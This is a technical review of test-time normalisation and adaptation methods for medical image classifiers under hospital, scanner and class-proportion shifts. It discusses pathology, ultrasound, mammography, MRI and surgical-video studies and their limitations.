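Pathology laboratories scan each slide, a thin slice of dyed tissue on glass, into an image of up to several gigabytes, which software cuts into thousands of small squares called patches. A single slide therefore supplies enough images to recompute a network's normalisation statistics, so a laboratory rarely has to wait for a batch to fill. Test-time normalisation also seems to suit the differences between laboratories, because a stronger dye or a scanner with another colour balance changes all of a hospital's patches in much the same way.

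Researchers have tested this retrospectively, on slides that hospitals had already collected and pathologists had labelled. The shifts are natural, but the predictions did not affect anyone's treatment.

### Camelyon17-WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets whose test data come from different places, times or people than the training data. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains about 450,000 patches from 50 lymph-node slides of patients with breast cancer, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier decides whether the central 32-by-32-pixel square of each 96-by-96-pixel patch contains any tumour.

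The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals. A fourth hospital supplies 34,904 patches for choosing between versions of a model, and a fifth supplies the 85,054 test patches. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most different, so it is probably harder than a typical new hospital. They cite earlier research that found staining to be the main difference between hospitals in such data, though scanners and patients can also differ.

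The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 ten times with different random seeds. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The 93.2% is probably too high, because those patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The 84.9% is also somewhat high, because they kept the version of each network that did best at the fourth hospital.

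At the fifth hospital, the standard deviation between copies was 6.4 points, so accuracies of 64% and 77% would both be unremarkable. Three training methods meant to make networks less dependent on the source of their data did no better, averaging 59.5% to 68.4%. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The patches are therefore not too hard to classify, and most of the original errors come from the change of hospital.

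*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many network designs on the same data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs can't explain all of it. The close relation that Taori and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy evidently does not hold here, so a hospital could not use ordinary accuracy to choose a model. The small number of slides may contribute to the spread, because the roughly 10,000 patches from each training slide are much less varied than 10,000 patches from different patients would be.

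### What ten images can correct

Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, use the term measurement shift for a change in equipment or procedure that leaves the thing being measured the same. They argue that a network affected by such a shift only has to recover the features it already had, rather than learn new ones.

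They tested this on Camelyon17-WILDS with a different split, training a ResNet-18 on one hospital and adapting it separately to each of the other four, with five random seeds. The network was 99.3% accurate at its own hospital but averaged 55.8% at the others with frozen statistics. Its expected calibration error there was 40.8%, so its confidence scores were very unreliable.

The table gives averages over the four new hospitals, in percent. AdaBN replaces the frozen statistics with those of the target images. BUFR, Eastwood and colleagues' own method, also trains weights.

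| Unlabelled images per class | 5 | 50 | 500 | All (over 15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN, accuracy | 82.6 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| AdaBN, calibration error | 14.7 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| BUFR, accuracy | 84.5 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| BUFR, calibration error | 12.8 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 |

With all the images, AdaBN recovers about two thirds of the lost accuracy, compared with a little under a third on ImageNet-C. Ten images are enough for 95% of this gain, whereas on ImageNet-C, using statistics from a batch of eight without the old ones was only slightly better than the frozen network. AdaBN probably does better here because the frozen statistics are so bad and the patches of tissue are so alike.

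However, half of these ten images contained tumour. AdaBN doesn't use labels, but choosing such a balanced sample requires them. A hospital that took ten patches at random from a new slide might well get none with tumour.

BUFR starts from the same idea as AdaBN but compares more than means and variances. Before deployment, it stores a histogram of each feature that the network computes just before its final decision. At the new hospital, it trains the earlier layers until the histograms match, starting with the first layers and gradually including later ones. If p and q are the old and new histograms of feature d, it minimises

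Σ ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)], summed over all features d,

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(b) log(p(b) / q(b)), summed over the bins b, is zero when the histograms are identical and grows as they diverge. A similar term covers the network's scores for the classes.

With all the images, BUFR was nearly six points more accurate than AdaBN. A simpler method, which trains the network on its own predictions, reached 90.6% but needed more than 50 images per class to improve clearly on AdaBN. Eastwood and colleagues chose the learning rates for these methods using labelled target images, which they acknowledge are rarely available in practice. AdaBN has no learning rate, so its results don't depend on those labels.

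### Adjusting the network or the image

Pathology software has long handled dye differences by changing the image instead of the network. Stain normalisation recolours a slide to resemble a reference slide from the training hospital. Two common methods, Macenko and Vahadane, estimate each dye's colour and its amount at every point, then redraw the image with the reference slide's dye colours. The result can vary with the choice of reference, and recolouring may distort the tissue structure shown in the image.

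Chattopadhyay, Gehlot and Singhal (2022), in *FUSION*, compared this approach with recomputing normalisation statistics. Their own method first passes all the target images through the network to collect running averages of the new means and variances. It then normalises each value x twice, with the target statistics (t) and the source statistics (s), and mixes the results:

y = γ [w (x − μₜ) / σₜ + (1 − w) (x − μₛ) / σₛ] + β.

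If a typical new value becomes 1 with the frozen statistics and 0 with the new ones, it becomes 0.2 with w = 0.8.

The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) in percent for an EfficientNet-B0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained it on slides from one Camelyon17 centre, C2, and tested it on slides from the other four, using their own larger patches. For the second half of the table, they also randomly varied the colours of the training images.

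| Training and method | C0 | C1 | C3 | C4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without colour augmentation** | | | | | |
| Frozen statistics | 50.3 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 64.0 | 53.4 |
| Macenko | 50.2 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Vahadane | 84.7 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 46.1 | 70.9 |
| Batch statistics, representative batches | 92.4 | 72.1 | 87.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Batch statistics, unrepresentative batches | 53.5 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
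| FUSION | 93.6 | 72.3 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 86.6 |
| **With colour augmentation** | | | | | |
| Frozen statistics | 93.3 | 75.3 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Macenko | 92.7 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| Vahadane | 93.4 | 80.5 | 88.8 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| Batch statistics, representative batches | 94.3 | 83.4 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 91.0 |
| Batch statistics, unrepresentative batches | 53.8 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
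| FUSION | 95.3 | 88.7 | 93.0 | 95.6 | 93.1 |

When the batches have the same class mix as the test set, new statistics clearly beat both kinds of stain normalisation on average. Macenko doesn't help the network trained without colour augmentation, and Vahadane helps at three centres but lowers accuracy by 18 points at C4. These results cover only two methods with particular reference images, and a laboratory that recolours its training slides as well as its test slides might do better.

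Colour augmentation alone raises the average about as much as new statistics alone, although it needs no images from the new hospital. Using both raises the average to 91.0%, much less than if the two gains simply added. The gains overlapped in the same way on ImageNet-C.

FUSION's mixture has only a small advantage over using target statistics alone. With colour augmentation, full replacement with the running averages gives 91.5% and the mixture gives 93.1%, and most of the difference comes from C1. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues selected w from four values between 0.6 and 0.9 by comparing results. A hospital without labelled images couldn't do this on its own slides.

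They also found that the number of batches used to collect the running averages mattered more than the size of each batch. Each batch replaces only part of the running average. If it replaces 10%, a common setting, the starting values still make up 35% of the average after ten batches and 12% after twenty. A laboratory that stops early may therefore keep more of the old values than it intended.

On TUPAC, a smaller pathology dataset from three centres, FUSION matched full replacement in some cases and outperformed it in others. For one pair of centres, every form of adaptation lowered accuracy, and FUSION lowered it least.

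Results were also less favourable for outlining tumours than for labelling patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the outlining network at C1 and measured the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Using new batch statistics raised the score from 62.8 to 70.6 at C0 but lowered it from 50.5 to 38.1 at C4, where with FUSION it fell only to 48.1. Scores varied widely between training runs, so the smaller differences at the other two centres are uncertain.

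### A gap in one study and none in another

After adaptation, Eastwood and colleagues' network was still 15 points less accurate at new hospitals than at its own. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found no remaining gap in accuracy between the test hospital and the training hospitals. They trained a ResNet-20 on Camelyon17-WILDS with the standard split, and used each batch's own statistics in both training and prediction. Calibration also improved, and the large differences between seeds disappeared. They concluded that batch normalisation causes much of the drop on this dataset, so they left the dataset out of their main comparison of methods.

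Their network never used frozen statistics, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. Training does not use frozen statistics, so the weights would have been the same either way, and the two groups did almost the same thing at test time.

The number of training hospitals is a better candidate. Seligmann and colleagues trained their network on slides from three hospitals, while Eastwood and colleagues used slides from one. A network trained on stains from three hospitals may learn to rely on features that hold up when colours change in ways that rescaling cannot undo. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' results support this indirectly. Colour augmentation, which also exposes a network to more varied stains, raised accuracy with new statistics from 85.8% to 91.0%.

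Architecture seems less important. Eastwood and colleagues' ResNet-18 and Chattopadhyay and colleagues' EfficientNet-B0 are quite different networks, but each learned from one hospital's slides without colour augmentation, and they averaged 84.0% and 85.8% after adaptation. The two groups used different patches and slightly different measures, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The choice of test hospital also affects the result. Eastwood and colleagues averaged over four test hospitals, whereas the standard split has one. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' first experiment, new statistics brought accuracy above 91% at two centres but only to 72% at C1. The gap was small at C0 and large at C1, so a study with a single test hospital could have found either. Koh and colleagues warn that one outside hospital may not be enough for an evaluation.

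The size of the gap also depends on accuracy at the training hospitals, which was 99.3% for Eastwood and colleagues' network. If that accuracy had been 93.2%, as it was for Koh and colleagues' DenseNet, and accuracy at other hospitals had stayed the same, the remaining gap would have been nine points instead of 15.

None of these experiments varied only the number of training hospitals, so the explanation remains an inference from studies that differ in several ways. It gives developers a reason to collect slides from several laboratories, even if the network will recompute its statistics later.

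### Half tumour in the benchmark, mostly normal tissue on a slide

Koh and colleagues balanced Camelyon17-WILDS so that half the patches in each part of the dataset contain tumour. This makes plain accuracy easy to interpret, but they note that classes in pathology are usually very unbalanced. Most of the tissue on a typical slide is normal, and many lymph nodes contain no tumour.

The calculation for a hospital with 10% tumours predicts more false alarms when a network trained on balanced patches takes its normalisation statistics from one ordinary slide. The calculation can't show how large the effect would be in a real network.

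Even a small rise in the false-alarm rate could matter, because a slide contains so many patches. If a slide has 10,000 patches of normal tissue, a false-alarm rate of 1% marks 100 of them as tumour. Pathologists therefore often judge software by whole slides, for example by how many tumours it finds at a given number of false alarms per slide. The classification results from Eastwood, Seligmann, Chattopadhyay and their colleagues are all for individual patches.

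None of the three groups compared a realistic proportion of tumour with a balanced one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues came closest by testing unrepresentative batches, which could contain only one class. Balanced accuracy with batch statistics was then between 51% and 54% at every centre, with or without colour augmentation in training. Switching from frozen to batch statistics lowered average accuracy from 84.0% to 53.1% for the network trained with augmentation, while the network trained without it lost little because its accuracy was already almost as low. A laboratory whose software already copes fairly well with a new stain could therefore lose the most accuracy by switching.

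Chattopadhyay and colleagues think this problem doesn't affect tumour outlining, because the pixels of one image usually belong to several classes. But the proportions of those classes may still differ from those in training. The experiment didn't test whether such a mismatch caused the drop at C4.

Eastwood and colleagues varied class proportions, but on pictures of everyday objects. They trained on computer-generated images and tested on photographs from the VisDA-C dataset, where cars make up 8% of the training images and 19% of the test images. They then removed and duplicated images until every class was equally common in both sets. Accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.6% with frozen statistics, but rose from 65.2% to 68.7% with AdaBN and from 72.9% to 83.1% with BUFR. Unequal proportions had evidently reduced the accuracy of both methods, especially BUFR, which matches whole histograms. The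 change from 50% tumour to a few percent would be larger than the change in the proportion of cars.

They recommend their method where a new hospital has different scanners and stains from the training hospital but a similar cancer rate. A similar rate among patients isn't enough if the developer has artificially balanced the training patches, because the proportion of cancerous patches in the slides then differs from that in the training data, even at the hospital that supplied the data.

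The ten-image result suggests a possible solution. A pathologist at the new hospital could pick five patches with tumour and five without, and the laboratory could compute the statistics from these once and freeze them. The class mix would match the balanced training data, and later slides with little tumour couldn't change the statistics. This requires ten labels, while Koh and colleagues added thousands of labelled patches with a single extra training slide. But Eastwood and colleagues measured the benefit on balanced patches, so the laboratory would still need to check for false alarms on whole slides.

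### Networks without batch normalisation

Seligmann and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best entries on the public ranking for Camelyon17-WILDS either had no batch normalisation, such as one based on a vision transformer, or used extensive data augmentation. Pathology foundation models are general-purpose networks pre-trained on large slide collections. Many are vision transformers, which usually have no frozen statistics to replace. With these models, a laboratory can still recolour the slides or vary the colours in training, because both methods change only the images.

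A model without frozen statistics can still respond to the hospital's stain or scanner, because layer normalisation can leave a recognisable pattern among the values it rescales. Researchers can look for such a pattern by training a simple classifier to predict the hospital from the model's features, as Li, Wang and colleagues did with channel statistics for two photograph collections. If that classifier succeeds, a tumour classifier built on the same features might use the hospital as a clue, for instance if one training hospital supplied most of the tumour slides.

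Being able to identify a slide's hospital from a foundation model's features doesn't prove harm, because the tumour classifier may ignore that information. Most of the Camelyon17 results come from networks trained on slides from one to three hospitals, so they can't establish how a foundation model behaves. A developer who builds on a foundation model would still need to test on labelled slides from hospitals that supplied no training data for either the foundation model or the tumour classifier.

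## Retrospective tests on ultrasound, mammography, MRI and surgical video

The pathology studies measured new normalisation statistics mostly on sets of patches in which half showed tumour, so they could not show how a realistic mix of healthy and diseased images would affect the result. In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) varied that mix using liver ultrasound images.

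### Fatty liver at a second hospital

The classifier detects fatty liver, a buildup of fat in the organ, in ultrasound images. It was trained on 7,529 images of 199 patients at a liver transplant centre, taken by several operators on seven machines over nine years. Fatty livers made up 84% of these images.

The test set came from another institution and contained 550 images of 55 patients. Fatty livers made up 69% of it. All the patients had obesity, which changes how sound waves travel through the body. Every image came from one machine that was absent from the training data. Diagnoses at both sites came from biopsies. The machine, the patients and the class proportions therefore all differed from those in training. Using only one machine favours test-time normalisation, because the images share a difference from the training data that normalisation can remove.

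Vianna and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and computed the new statistics from the whole test set. They repeated the test with equal numbers of healthy and fatty livers, with healthy livers alone and with fatty livers alone. They also added speckle noise, the graininess typical of ultrasound, at four strengths. Accuracies below are in percent, and those after adaptation were calculated from the published differences. "Selective" is the researchers' own fix, which replaces only some of the statistics.

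| Test images | Frozen, no noise | All new, no noise | Selective, no noise | Frozen, most noise | All new, most noise | Selective, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% fatty | 76.5 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 70.9 |
| 50% fatty | 65.8 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 48.0 | 59.9 | 58.6 |
| None fatty | 34.6 | 22.7 | 63.6 | 15.9 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| All fatty | 96.6 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 79.9 | 74.1 | 89.9 |

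Without noise, replacing all the statistics raised accuracy by about six points when both classes were present, but lowered it by 12 points when every liver was healthy and by 24 when every liver was fatty.

These accuracies imply that, with new statistics, the network called 77% of images fatty when no patient had a fatty liver and 73% when every patient had one. At every level of noise, both shares lay between 72% and 74%. The network could still tell patients apart in a mixed group, but not a healthy group from a sick one. Resetting the mean of every channel makes any batch resemble the training data on average, and most of the livers in the training data were fatty. The frozen network was also unreliable, calling 65% of the healthy livers fatty, but the share of images it called fatty did vary with the makeup of the group.

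Vianna and colleagues ran a control experiment that shows the effect of the class mix without a new machine or new noise. They used images from the same source as the training data and changed only the class proportions.

| Test images, training hospital | Frozen statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 84% fatty, as in training | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| 50% fatty | 71.9 | 67.2 |
| None fatty | 51.6 | 21.9 |
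| All fatty | 92.2 | 84.4 |

New statistics barely changed the score at the original class proportions and lowered it at all the others. With equal classes, they lowered it by nearly five points here but raised it by more than six at the second hospital. The class mix presumably did similar damage in both places, but at the second hospital the correction for the new machine outweighed it. Without labels, a hospital can't measure the two effects separately, so it can't tell in advance which will be larger.

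### Adapting only some of the channels

Vianna and colleagues traced most of the damage to the later layers. In the last layers of a well-trained network, the images of each class form a tight cluster, and the clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If one class dominates a batch, the batch mean lies close to that class's cluster. Subtracting this mean moves the cluster towards the decision boundary, and some of its images cross it. The other clusters hardly move relative to their own boundaries. This would explain why, on CIFAR-10, adapting to a batch of one class mainly made the network worse at recognising that class.

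In the early layers the classes are still mixed together, so a one-sided batch changes the statistics less. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adapting a network of about 30 normalisation layers only as far as the eighth to fifteenth kept much of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. But the best stopping point isn't obvious beforehand, and some channels respond to particular classes more than their neighbours do. The proposed repair therefore chooses channels individually:

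1. Before deployment, pass labelled training images through the network one class at a time. For class c, score each channel by (μ_c − μ_s)² + (σ_c − σ_s)², the squared Wasserstein distance between the statistics of that class and the frozen ones.
2. At test time, add up each channel's scores over the classes, with equal weights at first.
3. In every layer, keep the frozen statistics for the channels with the highest scores and use new statistics for the rest. The share of channels kept frozen rises evenly from none in the first normalisation layer to all in the last.
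4. Estimate the class proportions from the resulting predictions, weight the scores by these proportions, and repeat the third step once.

The method has nothing to tune, but the developer must compute the scores from labelled source data before handing over the classifier. It is also slower, taking 0.89 seconds to process a batch of 500 small photographs, compared with 0.39 for plain test-time normalisation and 0.23 for the frozen network.

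The researchers also tested the repair on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-26 and on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-18, using batches of 500 images. These are accuracies in percent at the highest corruption severity.

| Images in the batch | Frozen | All new | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, all 10 classes | 53.1 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 3 classes | 55.4 | 51.9 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 1 class | 59.2 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
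| ImageNet-C, 500 classes | 14.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet-C, 10 classes | 13.0 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet-C, 1 class | 14.0 | 0.8 | 10.8 |

When many classes are present, the repair gains two to four points less than replacing all the statistics. With few classes on CIFAR-10-C, it does much better than full replacement, and it beats the frozen network even with one class. On ImageNet-C with one class, it does worse than the frozen network, but not as badly as full replacement.

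The repair can still reduce accuracy considerably on uncorrupted images. On uncorrupted ImageNet pictures of a single class, accuracy was 70.8% with frozen statistics, 48.4% with the repair and 0.8% with all statistics replaced. On ultrasound images without added noise, the repair raised accuracy by 29 points for healthy livers but lowered it by 21 points for fatty livers, almost as much as plain test-time normalisation did. At the test hospital's actual class proportions, also without added noise, plain normalisation was nearly five points better than the repair.

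Part of the remaining error comes from not knowing the class proportions. On single-class CIFAR-10-C batches at the highest severity, choosing channels at random with the same rule for depth lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with the frozen network. Using scores with equal class weights reduced the loss to 1.3 points, and using the proportions estimated in the fourth step produced a gain of 3.8 points. With the true proportions, the gain was 8.1 points. An outside estimate of how common a disease is could therefore help the method, although no clinic would know the exact make-up of every batch.

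Vianna and colleagues also ranked every method they tested under each combination of class mix and corruption. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, none of the earlier adaptation methods had a better median rank than the frozen network. These ranks depend on how many of the class mixes were extreme. On the ultrasound images, where two of the four mixes were extreme, the frozen network ranked below most of the adaptation methods.

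### Skewed predictions before adaptation starts

Entropy minimisation, as in Tent, has a related weakness that can appear even when the batch is not unusual. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that a change in the images can push many members of one class across the decision boundary before adaptation begins. The network then predicts one class too often, which they call prediction bias. Entropy minimisation amplifies this bias by moving more images into the over-predicted class, until, in the worst case, every image gets the same label.

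They illustrate this with networks trained on data from the second of the five Camelyon17 hospitals, and with an ImageNet network on corrupted images. The shares are percentages.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
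| ImageNet-C, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Entropy minimisation almost removed the moderate initial skew at hospital 4. At hospital 5, the network classified 85% of patches as normal before adaptation and missed every tumour afterwards. Fog probably makes many photographs look like geyser steam, and the geyser class received a quarter of the predictions at the start and nearly all of them at the end.

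These networks use group normalisation, so the cases test entropy minimisation, not the replacement of frozen statistics. The cases also can't show how much skew is too much, because none has an initial skew between 62.8% and 85%.

A rival explanation, proposed in the work that introduced SAR, is that collapse is caused by a few images that change the weights by very large amounts. Nielen and colleagues tested this by sorting images by how much each would change the weights, then adapting the network to different portions of the sorted set. The choice of portion made little difference to performance, both where adaptation normally succeeds and where it normally fails. This is evidence against the explanation, at least for the configurations they tried.

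An operator could monitor the predicted class proportions without needing labels. A network that classifies a quarter of all photographs as geysers is obviously wrong. Skewed proportions are harder to interpret in a hospital, where 85% normal tissue may be correct, so the operator would need an independent estimate of how much tumour to expect.

### A correction that gives predicted classes equal weight

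Nielen and colleagues propose a correction called Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR). It keeps a running estimate P̂(k) of how often the network predicts each of the K classes. It then multiplies the entropy of every image by

1 / (K × P̂(ŷ)),

where ŷ is the class that the network predicts for that image. Suppose 85 of 100 patches are predicted normal and 15 tumour. A patch predicted normal gets weight 1 / (2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and one predicted tumour gets 1 / (2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Each group then has a total weight of 50, so the larger group no longer dominates the adjustment.

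This suits the Camelyon17 benchmark, where the two classes are equally common. On an ordinary slide with 10% tumour, a network that labelled every patch correctly would still give the tumour patches half the total weight. The correction does not force the predictions to be split equally between the classes, so the harm might be small, but the researchers did not test a realistic proportion of tumour. They acknowledge that their estimate may become unreliable when the class mix shifts. In one test of such a shift, where one class dominated each batch of ImageNet-C images, the network's accuracy with the standard setting was 38.2%, compared with 48.8% on shuffled images and 31.4% without adaptation.

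They evaluated the method on four medical collections. Besides Camelyon17, these were:

- Histopantum: 281,142 pathology patches from cancers of the colon, ovary, stomach and uterus, where a network trained on one organ has to find tumours in another
- MammoBench: 14,529 mammograms from five datasets, labelled normal or abnormal
- GliomaMRI: 1,146 three-dimensional brain scans from three datasets, labelled with one of three types of glioma, a brain tumour

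For the two pathology collections, the researchers trained each network on images from a single hospital or organ. The mammography and MRI datasets were too small for this, so they trained those networks on all datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. They adapted each network to 80% of the target images and then measured its performance on the other 20%, because an average taken during adaptation can hide a late collapse. The figures are percentages for convolutional networks.

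| Collection | Balanced accuracy, no adaptation | Balanced accuracy, Tent | Balanced accuracy, DSBR | AUROC, no adaptation | AUROC, DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 98.8 |
| Histopantum | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| MammoBench | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| GliomaMRI | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 68.1 |

On Camelyon17, Tent had a small average gain despite ending at about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, on a substantial share of the 20 hospital pairs. DSBR did not collapse this way on any pair.

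The mammography and MRI results are poor with or without adaptation. Guessing would give 50% on the mammograms and 33% on the brain scans. On held-out images from their own training datasets, the networks averaged only about 73% and 49%, so a change of hospital was not their main problem. The MRI networks classified every scan they had trained on correctly, which suggests they had memorised them. Adaptation can't make up for what a network didn't learn in training. The one-point improvement from adaptation on MRI is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and with a vision transformer, DSBR slightly lowered balanced accuracy on MRI, from 37.2% to 36.5%.

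Before adaptation on Camelyon17, AUROC was already 97.0%, but balanced accuracy was ten points lower, probably because the change of hospital had moved the scores relative to the threshold. Moving the threshold might recover much of the difference with less computation than training weights. Nielen and colleagues note that no method improved AUROC by more than one point on average over the four collections. They attribute this to entropy minimisation, which raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

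### Correcting scores for an estimated prevalence

If only the class proportions have changed, a hospital can correct the network's scores without changing its normalisation. Godau and colleagues tested such a correction on the same 30 tasks they had used to simulate prevalence shifts. Those shifts had worsened calibration and left thresholds in the wrong place. The tasks ranged from 1,200 to 121,583 images and from two to eight classes, and included X-rays, MRI, endoscopy, microscopy and retinal photographs.

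Their correction changes the raw scores φ(x) that the network computes before turning them into probabilities:

φ′(x) = φ(x) / t + b.

The number t makes all predictions more or less confident, as in temperature scaling. The vector b adds a separate amount for each class, which can raise the predicted probabilities of classes that are common at the new site. The developer fits t and b on labelled development images, weighting class k by its expected share at the new site divided by its share in the development data.

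Suppose a well-calibrated network, developed on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, gives an image an 80% chance of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. At a site where 10% of patients have the disease, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by 0.1 / 0.9. The new odds are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, so a doctor who relied on the uncorrected 80% would overestimate the patient's risk.

When the corrected networks chose the most probable class, they made 25% fewer errors on average than uncorrected networks, in a test that counted every mistake equally. The result held when the researchers added small random errors to the expected class proportions, which matters because a hospital would have to estimate those proportions from medical records or published studies.

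Scores measured during development were also misleading. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, the accuracy of uncorrected networks differed from its development value by up to 18 points. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, differed by up to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't depend on prevalence, so they were much more stable, but a clinic can't use them to predict how many of its alarms will be false.

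Godau and colleagues created the shift by removing images, so scanners and patients within each class stayed the same. The correction relies on this, so it won't repair scores that a new scanner has distorted. Adding test-time normalisation for the scanner creates another problem, because each score then depends on the other images in the batch. A hospital with both kinds of shift can't safely assume that applying the two corrections in turn will work, and none of these studies tested the combination.

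A method can try to infer unknown class proportions from the unlabelled images. *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains several classifiers that share their early layers, each adjusted for a population in which a different class dominates. At a new hospital, the method mixes the classifiers so that predictions change as little as possible when the images are rotated, shifted or made noisier.

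They tested it on CT scans, grading liver scarring in five stages at two outside hospitals and COVID-19 severity in six levels at a third. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test hospital | Cases | No adaptation | Tent | Mixed classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, hospital A | 99 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 61.0 |
| Liver, hospital B | 50 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 50.7 |
| COVID-19 | 370 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 40.2 |

Tent barely helped, which makes sense if the main difference was in the class proportions. Ma and colleagues checked this by resampling their training data to resemble hospital A, and performance improved as the proportions came closer to hospital A's. However, the method's gain at hospital B was only five patients.

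### Outlining organs, tumours and instruments

As Chattopadhyay and colleagues pointed out, test-time normalisation is better suited to segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, because one image usually contains several classes. Segmentation results may therefore not carry over to diagnosis.

No approach to test-time adaptation works everywhere. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on seven types of medical image, including MRI, CT, ultrasound and pathology. Methods that change the image itself were more stable when the shift in appearance was mild, while methods that align internal features or constrain the predictions did better on the boundaries of organs and tumours. Several methods lost much of their accuracy when hospitals or devices differed greatly.

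The benchmark pairs one source dataset with one target dataset for each type of image. A method that does well on the CT pair may suit CT in general, or only those two datasets. Some of the target datasets are also small, with 60 patients for MRI and 20 for CT.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new statistics from that of trained parameters in *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations*. Their network outlines instruments in video from robot-assisted operations. They took 901 frames from ten videos and simulated blood, blur, smoke and poor light at three strengths each. They averaged the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1, over these 12 conditions.

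| Method | Dice score | Time per frame, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 0.853 | 9.8 |
| New statistics only | 0.886 | 11.1 |
| Tent | 0.888 | 41.6 |
| Researchers' own method, LiteST-TTA | 0.888 | 70.7 |

Updating the normalisation statistics alone gave about 95% of Tent's gain and took little extra time. Training the parameters γ and β with the statistics frozen lowered the score to 0.847, mainly because this approach failed in very poor light. LiteST-TTA also uses the previous frame's outline as a guide, but it had no measurable advantage over a simpler method when both updated the network on the same frames.

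The network normalised each frame separately, a method that had reduced photograph classifiers to chance accuracy. The segmentation network probably coped better because segmentation relies on differences between regions within a frame, which remain after a channel's average is subtracted.

The average gain came mostly from one condition. Jiang and colleagues had chosen their frozen network using clean versions of the test frames, so they repeated the comparison, using five videos to choose the network and five others to test it. In the repeat, LiteST-TTA scored 0.808 in severe low light and the frozen network scored 0.325, but the frozen network was better in 10 of the 12 conditions. A gain of 0.48 in one condition adds 0.04 to a 12-condition average, which is more than the whole average gain in the first experiment.

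In theory, poor light is close to the best case for adaptation. The simulation darkened whole frames and reduced their contrast, which is nearly a uniform rescaling of the pixels. The simulated blood and smoke covered only parts of the frame, and blur removed detail. A surgical team could reasonably switch adaptation on when the picture becomes very dark and leave it off otherwise, though nobody has tested that rule on real faults in the operating theatre.

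### The number of patients behind the results

Replacing the normalisation statistics helped with an unfamiliar ultrasound machine and with very dark video, both of which change a whole set of images in much the same way. It made performance worse when the batch contained only one class, even at the hospital that had supplied the training data. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence for the medical gains, because the same failure appeared on ultrasound images and on large sets of photographs, and is expected from the algebra.

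The gain on ultrasound was measured on 550 images from 55 patients. Vianna and colleagues report an improvement of 5.6 points, with a spread of 4.2 points. That improvement is about 31 images, roughly as many as three patients supplied. Images of the same liver resemble each other, so the test contains much less independent information than the number of images suggests. All the false-alarm figures for the second hospital come from the healthy group, which has around 17 patients if each contributed a similar number of images.

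## External validation, field studies and monitoring in clinics

The fatty-liver result is based on one outside hospital and 55 patients. Systematic reviews collect many such external validations, which test an algorithm on images from places that supplied none of its training data. These reviews show how often performance falls at new sites, but most of the tests they cover are retrospective. Field studies, which are less common, examine what happens once nurses and radiologists use a system.

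### How many radiology algorithms lose performance elsewhere

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that reported both internal and external results for a total of 86 algorithms. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the external images. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

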